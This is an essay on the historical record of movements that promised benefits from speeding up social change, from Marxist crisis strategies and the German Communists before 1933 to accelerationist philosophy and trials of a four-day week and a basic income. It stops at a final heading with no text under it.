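# The Track Record of Movements That Promised Benefits from Speeding Up Social Change

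## What it means to speed up social change, and how to score the promises

Most political argument is about where a society should go. Some movements have also argued about the pace, holding that a change others expected to take generations should happen within years or at once. Accelerationism is the general name for the view that people should speed up some process of social, economic or technical change because the results will be better. The word also names a current in recent philosophy. The critic Benjamin Noys gave that current its label in 2010, according to *A Marxist heresy?*, a review essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*. The practice is much older, and socialists, state planners and free-market reformers have all promised benefits from faster change without using the word.

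Acceleration is deliberate when someone chooses a faster option over a slower one because it is faster. A war or an epidemic can transform a country more quickly than any government programme, but nobody offered it as a plan, so there is no promise to check.

The question has come up again over artificial intelligence. Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, wants to develop technology, and AI above all, as fast as possible. Its opponents, in a dispute that sharpened in 2026, favour pacing, which means slowing the growth of the most advanced systems' capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

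### Three routes to faster change

A crisis strategy means letting conditions worsen, or making them worse, in the belief that collapse will bring the desired order sooner. For example, a revolutionary might oppose poor relief because it props up the existing system. A crash programme is a plan, usually run by a state, to do in a few years what has elsewhere taken decades, such as building a steel industry. The remaining route is to lift the restraints on a market, a technology or a group of people in a single step and let everyone adapt afterwards. Shock therapy, in which a government frees prices, cuts its deficit and opens markets within weeks or months, is an example. The usual alternative is gradualism, which carries out the same kind of reform in stages, with later steps depending on how earlier ones turn out.

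These routes involve different bets. The crisis strategist bets on what people will build after a collapse, which the strategist barely controls. The crash-programme planner bets that steps other countries took one after another can overlap. Those who free a market all at once bet that the courts, banks and habits it needs will develop quickly once they are needed. Evidence against one bet doesn't automatically count against the others, though real programmes often mix them.

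The historian David Henkin (2016), in *Accelerationism and Acceleration*, distinguishes the transitive sense of acceleration, something political actors ought to do, from the intransitive sense, something already happening to the world. Accelerationist writers tend to conflate the two, as if perceiving that everything is speeding up led naturally to wanting to speed it up further. Henkin also thinks the claim that the world is speeding up gets too little scrutiny. Communications sped up dramatically in the two decades or so before the essay, but transport did not obviously do the same, and people in western Europe and North America had comparable feelings about new speeds a century earlier.

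Neither claim implies the other. One person may believe that change is already too fast and want to slow it down, while another may want to speed it up because they believe progress has stalled. If change was already speeding up, the backers of a fast programme can't take credit for all the change that followed it.

### Polanyi: the rate can matter as much as the direction

In *The Great Transformation*, the economic historian Karl Polanyi (1944) made the classic argument that the pace of change deserves attention in its own right. He used the example of the enclosures of Tudor England, when landlords hedged off open fields and commons and often turned ploughland into sheep pasture. Polanyi did not think enclosure was a mistake. Enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as unenclosed, yields rose where landlords kept it under the plough, and wool from the new pastures supplied a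 cloth industry that prepared the way for the cotton mills. But pasture needed fewer workers, and landlords pulled down the houses of people who had no other way to make a living.

From the 1490s at the latest until the 1640s, the Crown resisted enclosure with only short breaks. Nineteenth-century historians called this effort futile, and they had evidence. Parliament had to keep repeating its acts, landlords got their own servants sworn onto juries, and a single furrow driven across a field could be enough to escape the penalty for converting it to pasture. Polanyi replied that these historians had applied the wrong test, because a law that fails to stop a change may still slow it, and slowing it may have been the aim. The rate of change, he wrote, is "often of no less importance than the direction", and a government can frequently influence only the rate.

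On this account, the outcome depends on how fast change happens compared with how fast people can adjust. As an invented example, suppose enclosure in one county will eventually cost 1,000 families their farm work, and weaving can take on 50 new families a year. If the landlords enclose over twenty years, 50 families a year lose their land and all of them find looms. If the landlords finish in four years, 250 families a year lose their land, and at the end of the fourth year 800 families have neither land nor work. The last of them find work in year twenty, so both schedules end with all 1,000 families weaving. In a foreword to the 2001 edition of Polanyi's book, the economist Joseph Stiglitz makes the general point that rapid transformation destroys old safety nets before people have developed new ones.

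The accelerationist can answer that in the fast version of the example, the county gets the full benefit of enclosure sixteen years sooner. Polanyi dealt with this partly through a rule about the burden of proof, which was that if the immediate effect of a change is harmful, the final effect should be presumed harmful until someone shows otherwise. Advocates of speed generally presume that the final effect is beneficial until someone shows otherwise. I doubt that either rule can be settled without looking at particular cases.

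The historical evidence is weaker than the logic. Polanyi asserts that England escaped grave damage only because the Crown slowed enclosure, yet also grants that the laws never seem to have obstructed it seriously. Both could be true if a modest delay was enough, but the chapter doesn't estimate how fast enclosure would have gone without the laws. The closest comparison is seventeenth-century Spain, where Polanyi says too many sheep ruined the soil, and Spain differed from England in many other ways. Polanyi also thought governments should sometimes speed a change up rather than slow it down.

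### Popper: changing everything at once makes mistakes hard to find

Polanyi's concern was the people who have to live through a change. The philosopher Karl Popper worried about whether anyone could learn from it. Popper (1945), in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, contrasted two kinds of reformer. The utopian engineer settles on a blueprint of the ideal society and then rebuilds the whole to match. The piecemeal engineer looks for the most urgent evils and alters one institution at a time, unemployment insurance for instance, or the arbitration courts. (The political scientist James Scott later gave the name high modernism to strong confidence that planners can redesign society from above on scientific principles.)

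When a reformer changes one institution and the result disappoints, it is fairly clear where to look for the cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarises the argument that wide reforms make causes and effects too difficult to untangle. Suppose a government frees prices, sells its factories and rewrites the tax code in the same month, and output then falls. The cause may be any one of the three measures, any pair of them, or all three together. That makes seven possible explanations, without counting outside causes such as the weather.

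The problem is also political, because rebuilding a society inconveniences many people for a long time. Those in charge have to ignore unreasonable complaints, and they end up ignoring reasonable ones too. The sacrifices people have already made commit them to the blueprint, and powerful interests come to depend on its success. In such cases feedback fails, because information about results doesn't reach the people able to change course.

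Popper anticipated the objection that only large experiments can teach us about large changes, since socialism in one isolated village would teach us little. He answered that a new tax or a new kind of insurance is already an experiment on the real society, carried out under normal conditions and without remaking the rest. He also conceded that engineers can plan an entire factory in advance, because they can draw on a long history of small trials and errors. By the same reasoning, a country whose crash programme copies an industry that already works elsewhere is much better placed than one trying something nobody has done.

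Strictly speaking, this argument is about how much changes at once rather than how fast. A government can introduce a single tax overnight and still learn from it. But squeezing a series of changes into less time tends to make them overlap, and it leaves less time to see the results of one step before the next begins.

The philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander thinks Popper offered a false choice between mending one institution and rebuilding all of them. In *We can work it out*, Alexander (2024) proposes a middle course of tackling a cluster of connected problems together. The argument adapts a picture from evolutionary biology, a landscape in which each point is a combination of policies and its height is how well society does under them. A reformer who only steps uphill will stop on the nearest hilltop, even if a much higher one is across the valley. Reaching the higher hill means accepting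 that things get worse for a while. Alexander's examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the social reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after 1945.

I find this persuasive as a criticism of Popper but not much use as a guide to action, because nobody has a map of the landscape. Leaders of a failing programme also say things will be "worse for a while", and the two situations look alike from inside the valley. Alexander does add that the change should take no longer and cause no more hardship than people are willing to bear, and voters under both Roosevelt and Attlee could say when they had had enough.

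### Five questions for every case

Labels such as "utopian" and "piecemeal" are easy to hand out once the result is in, and unreliable before then. When writing the book, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper counted at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal. It is safer to put the same questions to every case:

1. What did the advocates promise, and by when? A promise without a date can't fail, because its supporters can always ask for more time.
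2. By what mechanism did they expect speed to bring the benefit? A good answer explains why the slow version would have done worse.
3. What happened? This includes the costs and who bore them, as well as whether the programme hit its target.
4. What did a slower path produce, or what would it probably have produced?
5. Could anyone in a position to act notice errors, and could they undo them? The second half concerns reversibility. A government can restore a tariff within weeks, but rebuilding a herd takes years, and famine deaths are permanent.

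Comparing promises with results follows Popper, whose piecemeal engineer goes step by step, "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved" (quoted by Econlib). That comparison is necessary, but it can't show what the programme contributed. For that we need a counterfactual, meaning what would probably have happened without the programme, or with a slower one.

An imaginary country's output had been growing by 3 per cent a year before a sweeping reform. Output was 100 in the year of the reform and 120 five years later, and the reformers claim credit for all 20 points. But five more years of 3 per cent growth would have brought output to about 116 anyway, so only about 4 points could be due to the reform. A neighbouring country with the same starting level and past growth kept its old policies and reached 122 because export prices were good. Compared with the neighbour,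 the reform may have lowered output by 2 points. The same rise therefore gives three different estimates of the reform's effect. Such comparisons can also favour reformers, because output that falls after a reform might have fallen further without it.

The neighbour is only useful if it is comparable, and governments don't choose their policies at random. Countries often resort to drastic measures when their economies are already collapsing, much as doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so a simple comparison will make the measures look worse than they are. The best remedy is a natural experiment, in which similar places were treated differently for reasons outside the researcher's control and, ideally, unrelated to how well each place would have done anyway. Alexander applies the term to Soviet central planning, but loosely, since there was no second Russia without the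 plan. Most of the history of accelerated change has this problem to some degree, so estimates of the slower path are rough.

### Why famous disasters are not enough

A history compiled only from disasters will show speed followed by ruin every time, whether or not fast programmes fail more often than slow ones. People also remember a famine caused by a rushed programme more easily than the deaths a quicker reform would have prevented, because the famine has a name and a date while those deaths are scattered over years and attached to no event. And once a fast reform works, people tend to forget that anyone called it reckless.

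The cases include Soviet industrialisation, the Great Leap Forward in China and the compulsory villages of Tanzania, but also some with much better reputations: the immediate end of slavery in Antigua, the Green Revolution in farming, and South Korea's drive to build heavy industry. Shock therapy is included because its results differed between Poland, Russia and Argentina, and the Marxists who waited for a crisis are included because their route had the least state power behind it. Each case had to meet two conditions: somebody had stated what speed would achieve, and there was a slower path, real or reasonably estimated, to compare the result with. Because the set is hand-picked, counting its successes and failures would not give the odds for the next attempt. How each programme worked or broke down is more useful evidence.

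## Marxists who expected crisis to bring revolution, 1848 to 1933

On 9 January 1848 Karl Marx, then in exile in Brussels, spoke about free trade at a public meeting of the city's Democratic Association. Two years earlier Britain had repealed the Corn Laws, its duties on imported grain, after manufacturers promised workers cheap food and high wages. In the speech, *On the Question of Free Trade*, Marx argued that wages would fall along with the price of bread. He still supported free trade, because he thought tariffs preserved the old order while "the free trade system hastens the social revolution". Some later philosophers have treated this conclusion as an early statement of accelerationism.

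In the speech, Marx assumed that free trade would set off a chain of effects. Cheaper food lets employers pay less, because competition pushes wages towards the bare cost of keeping a worker alive. Free trade also makes capital grow, and as capital grows it collects in fewer hands. Large firms split skilled work into simple tasks and buy machines, so more people compete for each job. Small manufacturers who go under become workers, as do small investors who can no longer live on falling interest. Firms produce more and more for markets they know little about. Gluts become more frequent and more severe, and each one concentrates capital further. As evidence, Marx cited the cotton mills of Manchester, which employed 1,088 spinners in 1829 and only 448 in 1841. The 448 tended 53,353 more spindles than the larger workforce had.

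Marx also expected free trade to show workers that their real opponent was the employer, because they could no longer blame tariffs for their low wages.

The speech gives no date for the revolution, and it doesn't explain how workers who understood their position would then overthrow a government. One of its own examples suggests that the fight over free trade could instead bring workers reform through Parliament. English landlords took revenge on the manufacturers for the repeal of the Corn Laws by helping to pass the Ten Hours' Bill, which cut the mill-hands' working day from 12 hours to 10, as workers had demanded for 30 years.

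### The slump of 1857

Revolutions broke out across Europe within weeks of the speech, and governments had defeated nearly all of them by the end of 1849. Marx and his collaborator Friedrich Engels concluded that the trade crisis of 1847 had caused the risings and that returning prosperity had then allowed the governments to survive. They therefore expected no new revolution until the next slump. *The Story of a Great Discovery* (Vygodsky, 1965) quotes a December 1851 letter in which Marx said he was more convinced than ever that no serious revolution would come without a commercial crisis. By 1855 he was predicting that such a crisis was near.

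The crisis that Marx and Engels expected came in 1857, beginning with bank failures in the United States and spreading to Britain and the Continent. Engels worked for his family's cotton firm in Manchester, where he could watch prices fall. In the *Letter to Karl Marx, December 11, 1857*, he called it splendid that overproduction had never been so general, and expected "tremendous consequences". Six days later, in the *Letter to Karl Marx, December 17, 1857*, he reported that prices were dropping daily and that the firm had recently had to advance money to his father. Marx filled three notebooks with material on the crisis and hurried to organize his years of economic study before the revolution he expected.

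Marx and Engels had correctly predicted the slump, but trade recovered during 1858 without the revolution they expected to follow. Their rule that crisis brings revolution rested on one case, the crisis of 1847 and the risings of 1848. Harvest failures, which had made food scarce and expensive in much of Europe just before 1848, were another possible cause of those risings. In December 1857, by contrast, Engels was reporting a glut of corn.

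### Bernstein's figures and the orthodox reply

By the 1890s the German Social Democratic Party (SPD) was the most influential Marxist party in the world, and many of its members expected capitalism to collapse soon. Eduard Bernstein, a leading party writer who had been close to Engels, attacked that expectation in a book published in German in 1899. In the English edition, *Evolutionary Socialism* (Bernstein, 1909), he accepted the general tendencies that Marx and Engels had described in the *Communist Manifesto* but argued that several of their specific conclusions were wrong, above all about how long the process would take.

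Bernstein's evidence came from tax returns and company records. In Prussia, the largest German state, the number of people with comfortable incomes rose about sevenfold between 1854 and 1894–95, while the population doubled. Bernstein conceded that Prussia had annexed richer provinces during that time and that prices had risen, but thought neither could explain such a large increase. A British thread trust, which looked like a clear case of concentration, had 12,300 shareholders. Small firms were surviving too. Of the more than ten million people in German industry in 1895, only a little over three million worked in large firms.

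Another argument did not rely on statistics. Industry was producing far more goods than before, and a handful of magnates could not consume them all, even with many servants. So either workers were getting richer or there was a large middle class.

Bernstein still wanted the working class to control the government. He disagreed with other Marxists about whether a sudden catastrophe would help, and thought "a steady advance" offered more security for lasting success than a crash did.

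Karl Kautsky, the party's leading theorist, had at first hoped to win Bernstein back through private letters, according to Weekly Worker's *Completely different foundations*. At the party's 1898 congress, Kautsky objected that if capitalists were multiplying and the propertyless were not, socialists would never reach their goal. Bernstein answered that both groups could grow at once. Rosa Luxemburg replied more convincingly that a company with thousands of shareholders is still one company, and that the spread of shares showed many small capitals merging into a few large enterprises, as Marx had predicted. She and Bernstein were partly counting different things, since his tax returns counted owners and she was interested in firms.

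In *Testing Marx*, Bartels, Kersting and Wolf (2023) statistically tested the claims of Kautsky's and Bernstein's sides, using official records for 28 Prussian districts and 544 counties between 1874 and 1913. They used each county's distance from coal-bearing rock to isolate the effect of growing industrial capital, an approach close to a natural experiment. Kautsky's side was right that this growth raised inequality. In the industrial districts, the richest 1 per cent took about 17 per cent of income in the 1870s and more than 20 per cent by 1900. But the growth of capital did not produce larger firms or more socialist votes. Socialist votes were associated with trade union activity, and successful strikes with lower inequality, as Bernstein's side had argued.

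The findings about unions are weaker than the one about capital because they are associations that something else might explain. The study also measures concentration by workers per firm, which is a poor guide to who owned the shares. Still, the crisis strategy depended on hardship turning into support for socialism, and in these data organisation predicted that support better than inequality did.

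### The March Action of 1921

The SPD kept its Marxist programme but put its effort into elections and unions, and in 1914 it backed the war. Its radical opponents founded the Communist Party of Germany (KPD) at the turn of 1918–19. In December 1920 the left wing of another socialist party joined them, which made the KPD a mass party of some 450,000 to 500,000 members.

Paul Levi, the party's joint leader, wanted to use this strength patiently. In January 1921 the Communists published an open letter inviting the other workers' parties and the unions to campaign together for better living standards. Levi lost control in February, after a quarrel with the Communist International (Comintern), the Moscow-based body to which all Communist parties belonged. The new leaders took up what they called the "theory of the offensive". Lewis (2021) explains in *Before, during and after March* that, according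 to this theory, Germany was ripe for revolution and even a minority party could speed it up through bold actions or provocations. August Thalheimer, one of the new leaders, wanted the party to provoke the security police into clashes.

On 16 March 1921, the Social Democratic governor of Prussian Saxony announced that police would occupy the mining and factory districts around Halle. The Communist leaders met the next day. Friedmann's *Märzkämpfe 1921* quotes a speaker who predicted that two or three million non-Communist workers would fight alongside the party. About 200,000 people across Germany joined strikes or other acts of support, and Lewis estimates that some 3,000 took up arms.

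When workers failed to rise, party activists tried to create the crisis themselves. They faked kidnappings of their own militants, derailed trains and blew up buildings belonging to workers' cooperatives, hoping people would blame the counter-revolution. The party called a general strike on 24 March, but this mostly set strikers against colleagues who wanted to keep working. The last occupied factory, the Leuna chemical works, surrendered on 29 March, and the party withdrew the strike order two days later, according to Broué's *Germany 1921* (1964). About 180 people died, 35 of them police officers. Police arrested more than 6,000 people, and courts sent 4,000 to prison.

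Historians disagree about how many members the party lost through its two-week effort. Broué gives 100,000, and Lewis gives a similar figure, about a quarter of the membership. Friedmann says the party lost two thirds of its nearly 450,000 members, or close to 300,000.

Levi published a pamphlet calling the rising the greatest putsch in history of the kind favoured by the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin. The party expelled him in April. Its central committee had already resolved that the defeat was only superficial and that the action held the seeds of broader ones. Lenin thought in private that Levi was largely right. That summer he made the Comintern's Third Congress drop the theory of the offensive and look for allies among other workers, though the congress also called the March Action a step forward. Levi's criticism thus reached people able to change course, although the German party had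 expelled him for it.

### The Third Period and "social fascism"

The correction didn't last. Weber's *Die Wandlung des deutschen Kommunismus* (1969) describes how the German party changed between 1924 and 1929 from one whose factions argued openly into one that paid officials ran on Moscow's instructions. The 1927 party congress still elected people of different tendencies to the central committee, but the 1929 congress chose a uniform body that applauded the leadership. By then nearly all the members who favoured working with the SPD had left or been expelled, including Thalheimer, who had learned from 1921. The rival party they founded attracted little more than 4,000 people.

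In the summer of 1928 the Comintern's Sixth Congress announced that capitalism had entered a "Third Period". The first had been the revolutionary wave after 1917 and the second a partial recovery. The third would bring economic crisis, war and a new round of revolutions. The economic forecast looked right a year later, when the American stock market crashed. By early 1932 about six million Germans were out of work.

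The political part of the forecast was that workers would now abandon reform, and that the main obstacle was the party still offering it. From 1929 the Comintern called Social Democrats "social fascists". It reasoned that decaying capitalism could survive only through fascism, so the SPD was helping fascism by keeping workers loyal to capitalism. Communists could invite individual Social Democratic workers to join them but were to refuse agreements with the party's leaders. Many German Communists had their own reasons to accept the label. In May 1929 the Berlin police, under a Social Democratic chief, killed about 30 people while suppressing banned May Day demonstrations.

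The line had its clearest practical test in Prussia, which held about three fifths of Germany's population. The Social Democrat Otto Braun led a coalition there that controlled a large police force and was the strongest Social Democratic government in the country. In 1931 the Stahlhelm, a right-wing veterans' league, forced a referendum on dissolving the Prussian parliament early, and the Nazis supported it. The Communists at first opposed the campaign, but in July, under pressure from Moscow, they joined the Stahlhelm and the Nazis in trying to bring down Braun's government, and renamed the campaign the "red referendum". On 9 August about 9.8 million people voted yes, some 37 per cent of the electorate. The proposal needed half, so Braun's government survived.

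Support for the three parties in national elections moved as follows, in per cent of the vote:

| Election | Communists | Social Democrats | Nazis | Communists and Social Democrats together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 10.6 | 29.8 | 2.6 | 40.4 |
| September 1930 | 13.1 | 24.5 | 18.3 | 37.6 |
| July 1932 | 14.3 | 21.6 | 37.3 | 35.9 |
| November 1932 | 16.9 | 20.4 | 33.1 | 37.3 |
| March 1933 | 12.3 | 18.3 | 43.9 | 30.6 |

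The Communists gained votes at every election up to November 1932, and by Weber's figures they had over 300,000 members and nearly six million voters that year. But between May 1928 and November 1932 their share of the vote rose by 6.3 points while the Social Democrats' fell by 9.4, so the two parties together had a smaller share than before the worst depression in modern German history. The Nazis gained 30.5 points over the same period.

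### The belief that Hitler would not last

Hermann Remmele, one of the German Communist Party's top leaders, set out its expectations in the Reichstag, the national parliament, on 14 October 1931. He said that once the fascists were in power, the working class would unite and sweep everything away. The Communists did not fear the fascists, he said, because a fascist government would fail faster than any other. Leon Trotsky, the exiled Bolshevik, reprinted the passage that winter as a warning. He argued that a Nazi government would destroy the workers' organisations before they could take advantage of its failures.

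People often sum up this attitude with the slogan "After Hitler, our turn" and often credit it to Ernst Thälmann, the party leader. The slogan can't be traced with any confidence to a speech by Thälmann or to a party resolution. Remmele's speech is the closest well-documented statement, and it contains the same idea but not the phrase.

The belief had some basis. Germany had three chancellors in 1932, and the Nazis lost two million votes between July and November of that year. Conservatives who helped Hitler into office also thought they could control him. The Communists went further and treated a Nazi government as a stage on the way to a Communist one.

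President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. The Communists called a general strike that day, but hardly anyone followed. After an arsonist burned the Reichstag on 27 February, the government suspended civil liberties and arrested thousands of Communists, including Thälmann. The party still won 81 seats in the 5 March election, which was held amid Nazi terror, but the government never let its deputies take their seats. In May the Nazis seized the trade unions, and in June they banned the SPD.

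On 1 April 1933 the Comintern's executive declared that the German party's policy had been correct and that open fascist dictatorship would speed up Germany's progress towards revolution, because it destroyed workers' illusions about democracy and freed them from Social Democratic influence. Marx had supported free trade on similar grounds, arguing that it would hasten revolution. No revolution followed in Germany, and Hitler ruled until the Allied armies defeated him twelve years later. The SS shot Thälmann in a concentration camp in 1944. Remmele had joined a short-lived opposition to Thälmann in 1932 and then gone to the Soviet Union, where Stalin's police executed him in 1939.

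The Comintern reversed itself at its Seventh Congress in the summer of 1935. Georgi Dimitrov, its new leader, called for a "popular front" of Communists, Social Democrats and even liberals against fascism. The correction took about two and a half years, and by then Germany no longer had a legal Communist party.

### Could a united left have stopped Hitler?

Weber argues that the German Communist Party's course from 1929 to 1933 contributed substantially to the fall of the Weimar Republic, the democracy founded after the First World War. Broué blames the Communists and Social Democrats equally for the disaster. Neither verdict shows whether cooperation between the two parties would have worked.

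There is a case that the Social Democrats and Communists might have stopped Hitler by working together. In November 1932 the two parties combined outpolled the Nazis by about four points. Workers of all parties had also acted together in March 1920, when right-wing officers and their allies seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch and a general strike helped defeat them within days. The Communists also contributed to the deadlock in parliament. After both elections of 1932, they and the Nazis together held a majority in the Reichstag, so no government could rely on parliament, and power moved to Hindenburg and the circle of advisers who eventually chose Hitler.

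But the SPD and the Communists never had a majority between them, and outpolling the Nazis would not have stopped Hindenburg from appointing Hitler. A general strike was less powerful with six million unemployed than it had been against the putsch of 1920. Civil servants had refused to obey the putschists, whereas Hitler had taken office legally. An open alliance with the Communists might have driven frightened middle-class voters to the Nazis even faster. The SPD also had reason to refuse one, since the Communists said they wanted to abolish parliamentary government.

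The most plausible alternatives involve smaller changes at earlier dates. In the presidential election of 1925, Hindenburg beat the Catholic centrist Wilhelm Marx by about 900,000 votes, while Thälmann, who had no chance of winning, took 1.9 million. If a little under half of Thälmann's voters had backed Marx, Hindenburg would have lost, and someone else would have been president in January 1933 if the later elections had gone the same way. Thälmann's candidacy came before the Third Period but reflected the same refusal to support a moderate against the right.

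On Weber's account, the Communist leadership had spent five years removing the people in the party who would have wanted a full alliance, so a united front in 1932 was unlikely. That hardly excuses the strategy, because the Communists were wrong about what Hitler's victory would bring them, whether or not they could have stopped him.

Gradual reform also failed in Germany, where the Nazis destroyed the SPD too. It did better in Sweden, where the Social Democrats took office in 1932, agreed with the Farmers' Party the next year on public works and farm support, and governed almost without interruption until 1976. Sweden had a milder depression and had not recently lost a war, so the comparison shows only that hard times could also strengthen a reformist party.

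### Who gains votes after a financial crisis

Germany might be an unusual case. In *Going to Extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) checked the general pattern using 827 parliamentary elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. They tracked voting for up to ten years after the start of each recession that came with a banking crisis, and compared it with voting after ordinary recessions. To check whether the depth of the downturn alone explained the results, they also compared it separately with voting after severe economic disasters that involved no financial crash.

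In the five years after a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their vote by about 30 per cent on average, so a party with 10 per cent of the vote would rise to about 13. The far left did not make equal gains. Governments' majorities shrank, and strikes, riots and demonstrations became much more common. Ordinary recessions had little or no such effect, and non-financial disasters had much weaker effects.

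The results depend partly on how Funke and colleagues classified the parties. For instance, they counted right-wing populists as far right and Italy's Five Star Movement as far left. They also left out extremist parties before 1919 for lack of reliable sources, so the study doesn't show who gained from the crisis of 1857. The effects are mostly temporary. Cohen-Setton, summarising the research for the think tank Bruegel, reports that a decade after a crisis, far-right voting was no longer significantly different from its historical average.

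The Bolsheviks took power in Russia in 1917 without winning an election, so a revolutionary could object that votes are the wrong measure. Russia is not among the 20 countries, and by then it had gone through three years of war and the collapse of its monarchy. A breakdown on that scale may allow a small, disciplined party of the left to take power. Marx and Engels in 1857 and the German Communists after 1929 were counting on only an economic slump, in countries whose armies and police still obeyed orders.

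## Accelerationist philosophy since the 1970s

Marx supported free trade because he expected it to hasten a workers' revolution. In France, the strikes and student protests of May 1968 shook the government without ending capitalism, and some radicals began to ask whether the market might undo the old order more thoroughly than its opponents could. In *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari considered two paths. A poor country could withdraw from the world market, as the economist Samir Amin advised, though they thought this revived a fascist economic policy. Or people could go further in the direction the market was already moving and "accelerate the process", a phrase they borrowed from Nietzsche. They made this suggestion in only a few lines and qualified it with "perhaps".

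The process they had in mind was deterritorialisation, their word for loosening the ties that hold people, things and activities to a fixed place or purpose. A villager in Tudor England had a plot of land, customary rights, and duties to a lord. After enclosure, the villager could sell a day's work to any employer in any town. Money has a similar effect on goods because it lets people trade things that custom once kept apart.

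Deleuze and Guattari thought capitalism did more of this loosening than any earlier society but also kept tying things back down. If workers organise, for example, employers and governments can give unions a recognised role, and profits continue. Going further would mean loosening things faster than anyone could tie them back down. They called the limit of this process schizophrenia, meaning freely flowing desire rather than the clinical condition, and warned against confusing this limit with capitalism itself.

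Deleuze and Guattari argued that capitalism feeds on the crises it causes, and they did not recommend a crisis strategy. "No one has ever died from contradictions," they wrote, in a passage that Neon Vagabond's *Deleuze and Guattari* reproduces. On that view, the German Communists were wrong to expect the slump to end capitalism. But Deleuze and Guattari never explained what people should do to accelerate the process, or how anyone would live afterwards, so they made no promise that can be checked against results.

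### Nick Land: capital as a machine that escapes its makers

The British philosopher Nick Land kept the idea of acceleration without the hope that it would bring liberation. He taught at the University of Warwick, where he and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit in 1995. The group mixed philosophy with science fiction and the occult. Land's essays from this period, collected in *Fanged Noumena* (2011), are written in a dense slang drawn from computing, biology and horror.

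Accelerationism depends on the idea of positive feedback, in which a change pushes a system further the way it is already going. A thermostat uses negative feedback, turning the heating off when the room gets too warm. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), Land described commerce and industry as a positive feedback loop. For example, a company sells faster chips, and its customers use them to make more money, some of which they spend on the next generation of chips. As software takes over trading, design and management, each turn of the loop needs less human judgement.

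Land concluded that capital and machine intelligence are one process, and that mankind is its "temporary host, not its master". According to Epoch Magazine, he increasingly treated trade, empire and law as surface effects of this process.

Land left Warwick in the late 1990s, later moved to Shanghai, and became a leading writer of the anti-democratic "neo-reactionary" right. According to d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, Land accuses universities, the media and state bureaucracies of obstructing the acceleration towards machines that surpass human intelligence. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the theory, because if a bureaucracy can obstruct the process, people still have some control over its pace.

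### Noys names the current and criticises it

Benjamin Noys gave accelerationism its name in 2010 and meant it as a criticism. The philosopher Vincent Lê (2026) recounts in *The no-human future* that Noys was describing some French theorists who wanted to radicalise capitalism itself on the principle of "the worse the better".

The philosopher Peter Wolfendale objected that none of the current's main writers had wanted to increase suffering so that capitalism would collapse. Land, in his view, simply likes capitalism. Wolfendale is right about Deleuze and Guattari, who didn't believe in collapse through contradictions, but his objection doesn't answer Noys's other complaint, about technology. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) argues that accelerationists were right to question the left's fear of machines but mostly replaced it with an equally uncritical love of them, turning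 technology into a mythic force and neglecting the question of who controls it. Noys thinks the left-wing current has faded, while the right-wing one survives in a violent fringe and, in business, as effective accelerationism.

### The left version and its four demands

Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams tried to return accelerationism to the question of control. Their *Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013) argued that capitalism had begun to hold back technology, wasting it on patent disputes and slightly better gadgets. Deleuze and Guattari had similarly written that firms delay innovations until market forecasts justify them. Srnicek and Williams wanted the left to take over modern logistics and computing instead of retreating into small local protests. Land replied that their distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration was an invention, because anything that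 reliably speeds society up is capital by definition.

In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams made four demands: full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income and a weaker work ethic. They expected these to reinforce one another. People with a basic income could turn down bad jobs, so employers would have to raise pay or buy machines. A shorter week would make labour scarcer, with the same result. The machines would create the wealth to pay for the income, and people who no longer judged each other by their jobs would accept the arrangement.

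Srnicek and Williams set no deadline and expected to need decades of patient organising, as free-market economists had after the Second World War. Their politics was therefore much slower than the label "accelerationist" suggests.

Full automation has not happened. Srnicek and Williams treated it as a goal to work towards and doubted that anyone would ever fully achieve it. Machines have since taken over many tasks, particularly in writing and programming, but across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, the share of working-age people with jobs rose from about 65 per cent in 2013 to at least 70 per cent in 2024.

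The shorter working week has the best trial results. In the second half of 2022, 61 British organisations with about 2,900 workers tried a four-day week on full pay. Average weekly hours fell from 38 to 34, rather than to the 32 that a full day off would suggest, and 56 of the organisations kept the policy after the trial. Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues (2025) studied 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries, comparing them with 285 employees at 12 companies that had not changed their hours. After six months, the employees on shorter hours reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better health.

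The organisations had volunteered and the employees rated themselves, so employers forced by law to cut hours might get worse results. The trials also worked for a different reason from the one Srnicek and Williams gave. Employers kept the four-day week because staff got about as much done in less time, which does little to make labour scarce or give employers a reason to buy machines.

National policy has changed less. Spain's government tried to cut the legal maximum working week from 40 hours to 37.5, but parliament rejected the bill in September 2025. Gradual change has a better record here. After a strike in 1984, the German metalworkers' union won a 35-hour week in stages, from 40 hours to 38.5 in 1985 and 35 in 1995.

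No country pays a basic income large enough to live on. Swiss voters rejected one by 77 per cent to 23 in 2016. The Marshall Islands began paying every resident citizen in late 2025, but only about $200 a quarter.

The most informative trial so far took place in Texas and Illinois, where the research organisation OpenResearch gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions, from late 2020. A control group of 2,000 got $50 a month. A lottery assigned people to the groups, so later differences between them are probably effects of the money. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the control group and spent most of the extra time on leisure. Recipients' labour market participation was 2 percentage points lower, and their incomes, excluding the payments, were about $1,500 a year lower.

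Srnicek and Williams wanted people to work less, so the drop in hours fits their aims, though an economist may count it as a loss. But they also expected a basic income to let people hold out for better jobs, and Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in job quality, with enough data to rule out even a small one. The trial can't settle the matter, because employers have no reason to improve their offers for 1,000 people scattered across two states, and everyone knew the payments would end. A permanent payment to a whole country might change wages in a way that no trial of this kind would detect.

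**The work ethic** has weakened a little in public opinion but hardly at all in law. King's College London reported in 2023 that 43 per cent of British survey respondents said it would be a good thing if people placed less importance on work, up from 26 per cent in 1981. But in 2025 the US Congress required many poorer adults to work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month to qualify for health coverage, starting by 2027.

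### Which of Land's predictions anyone can check

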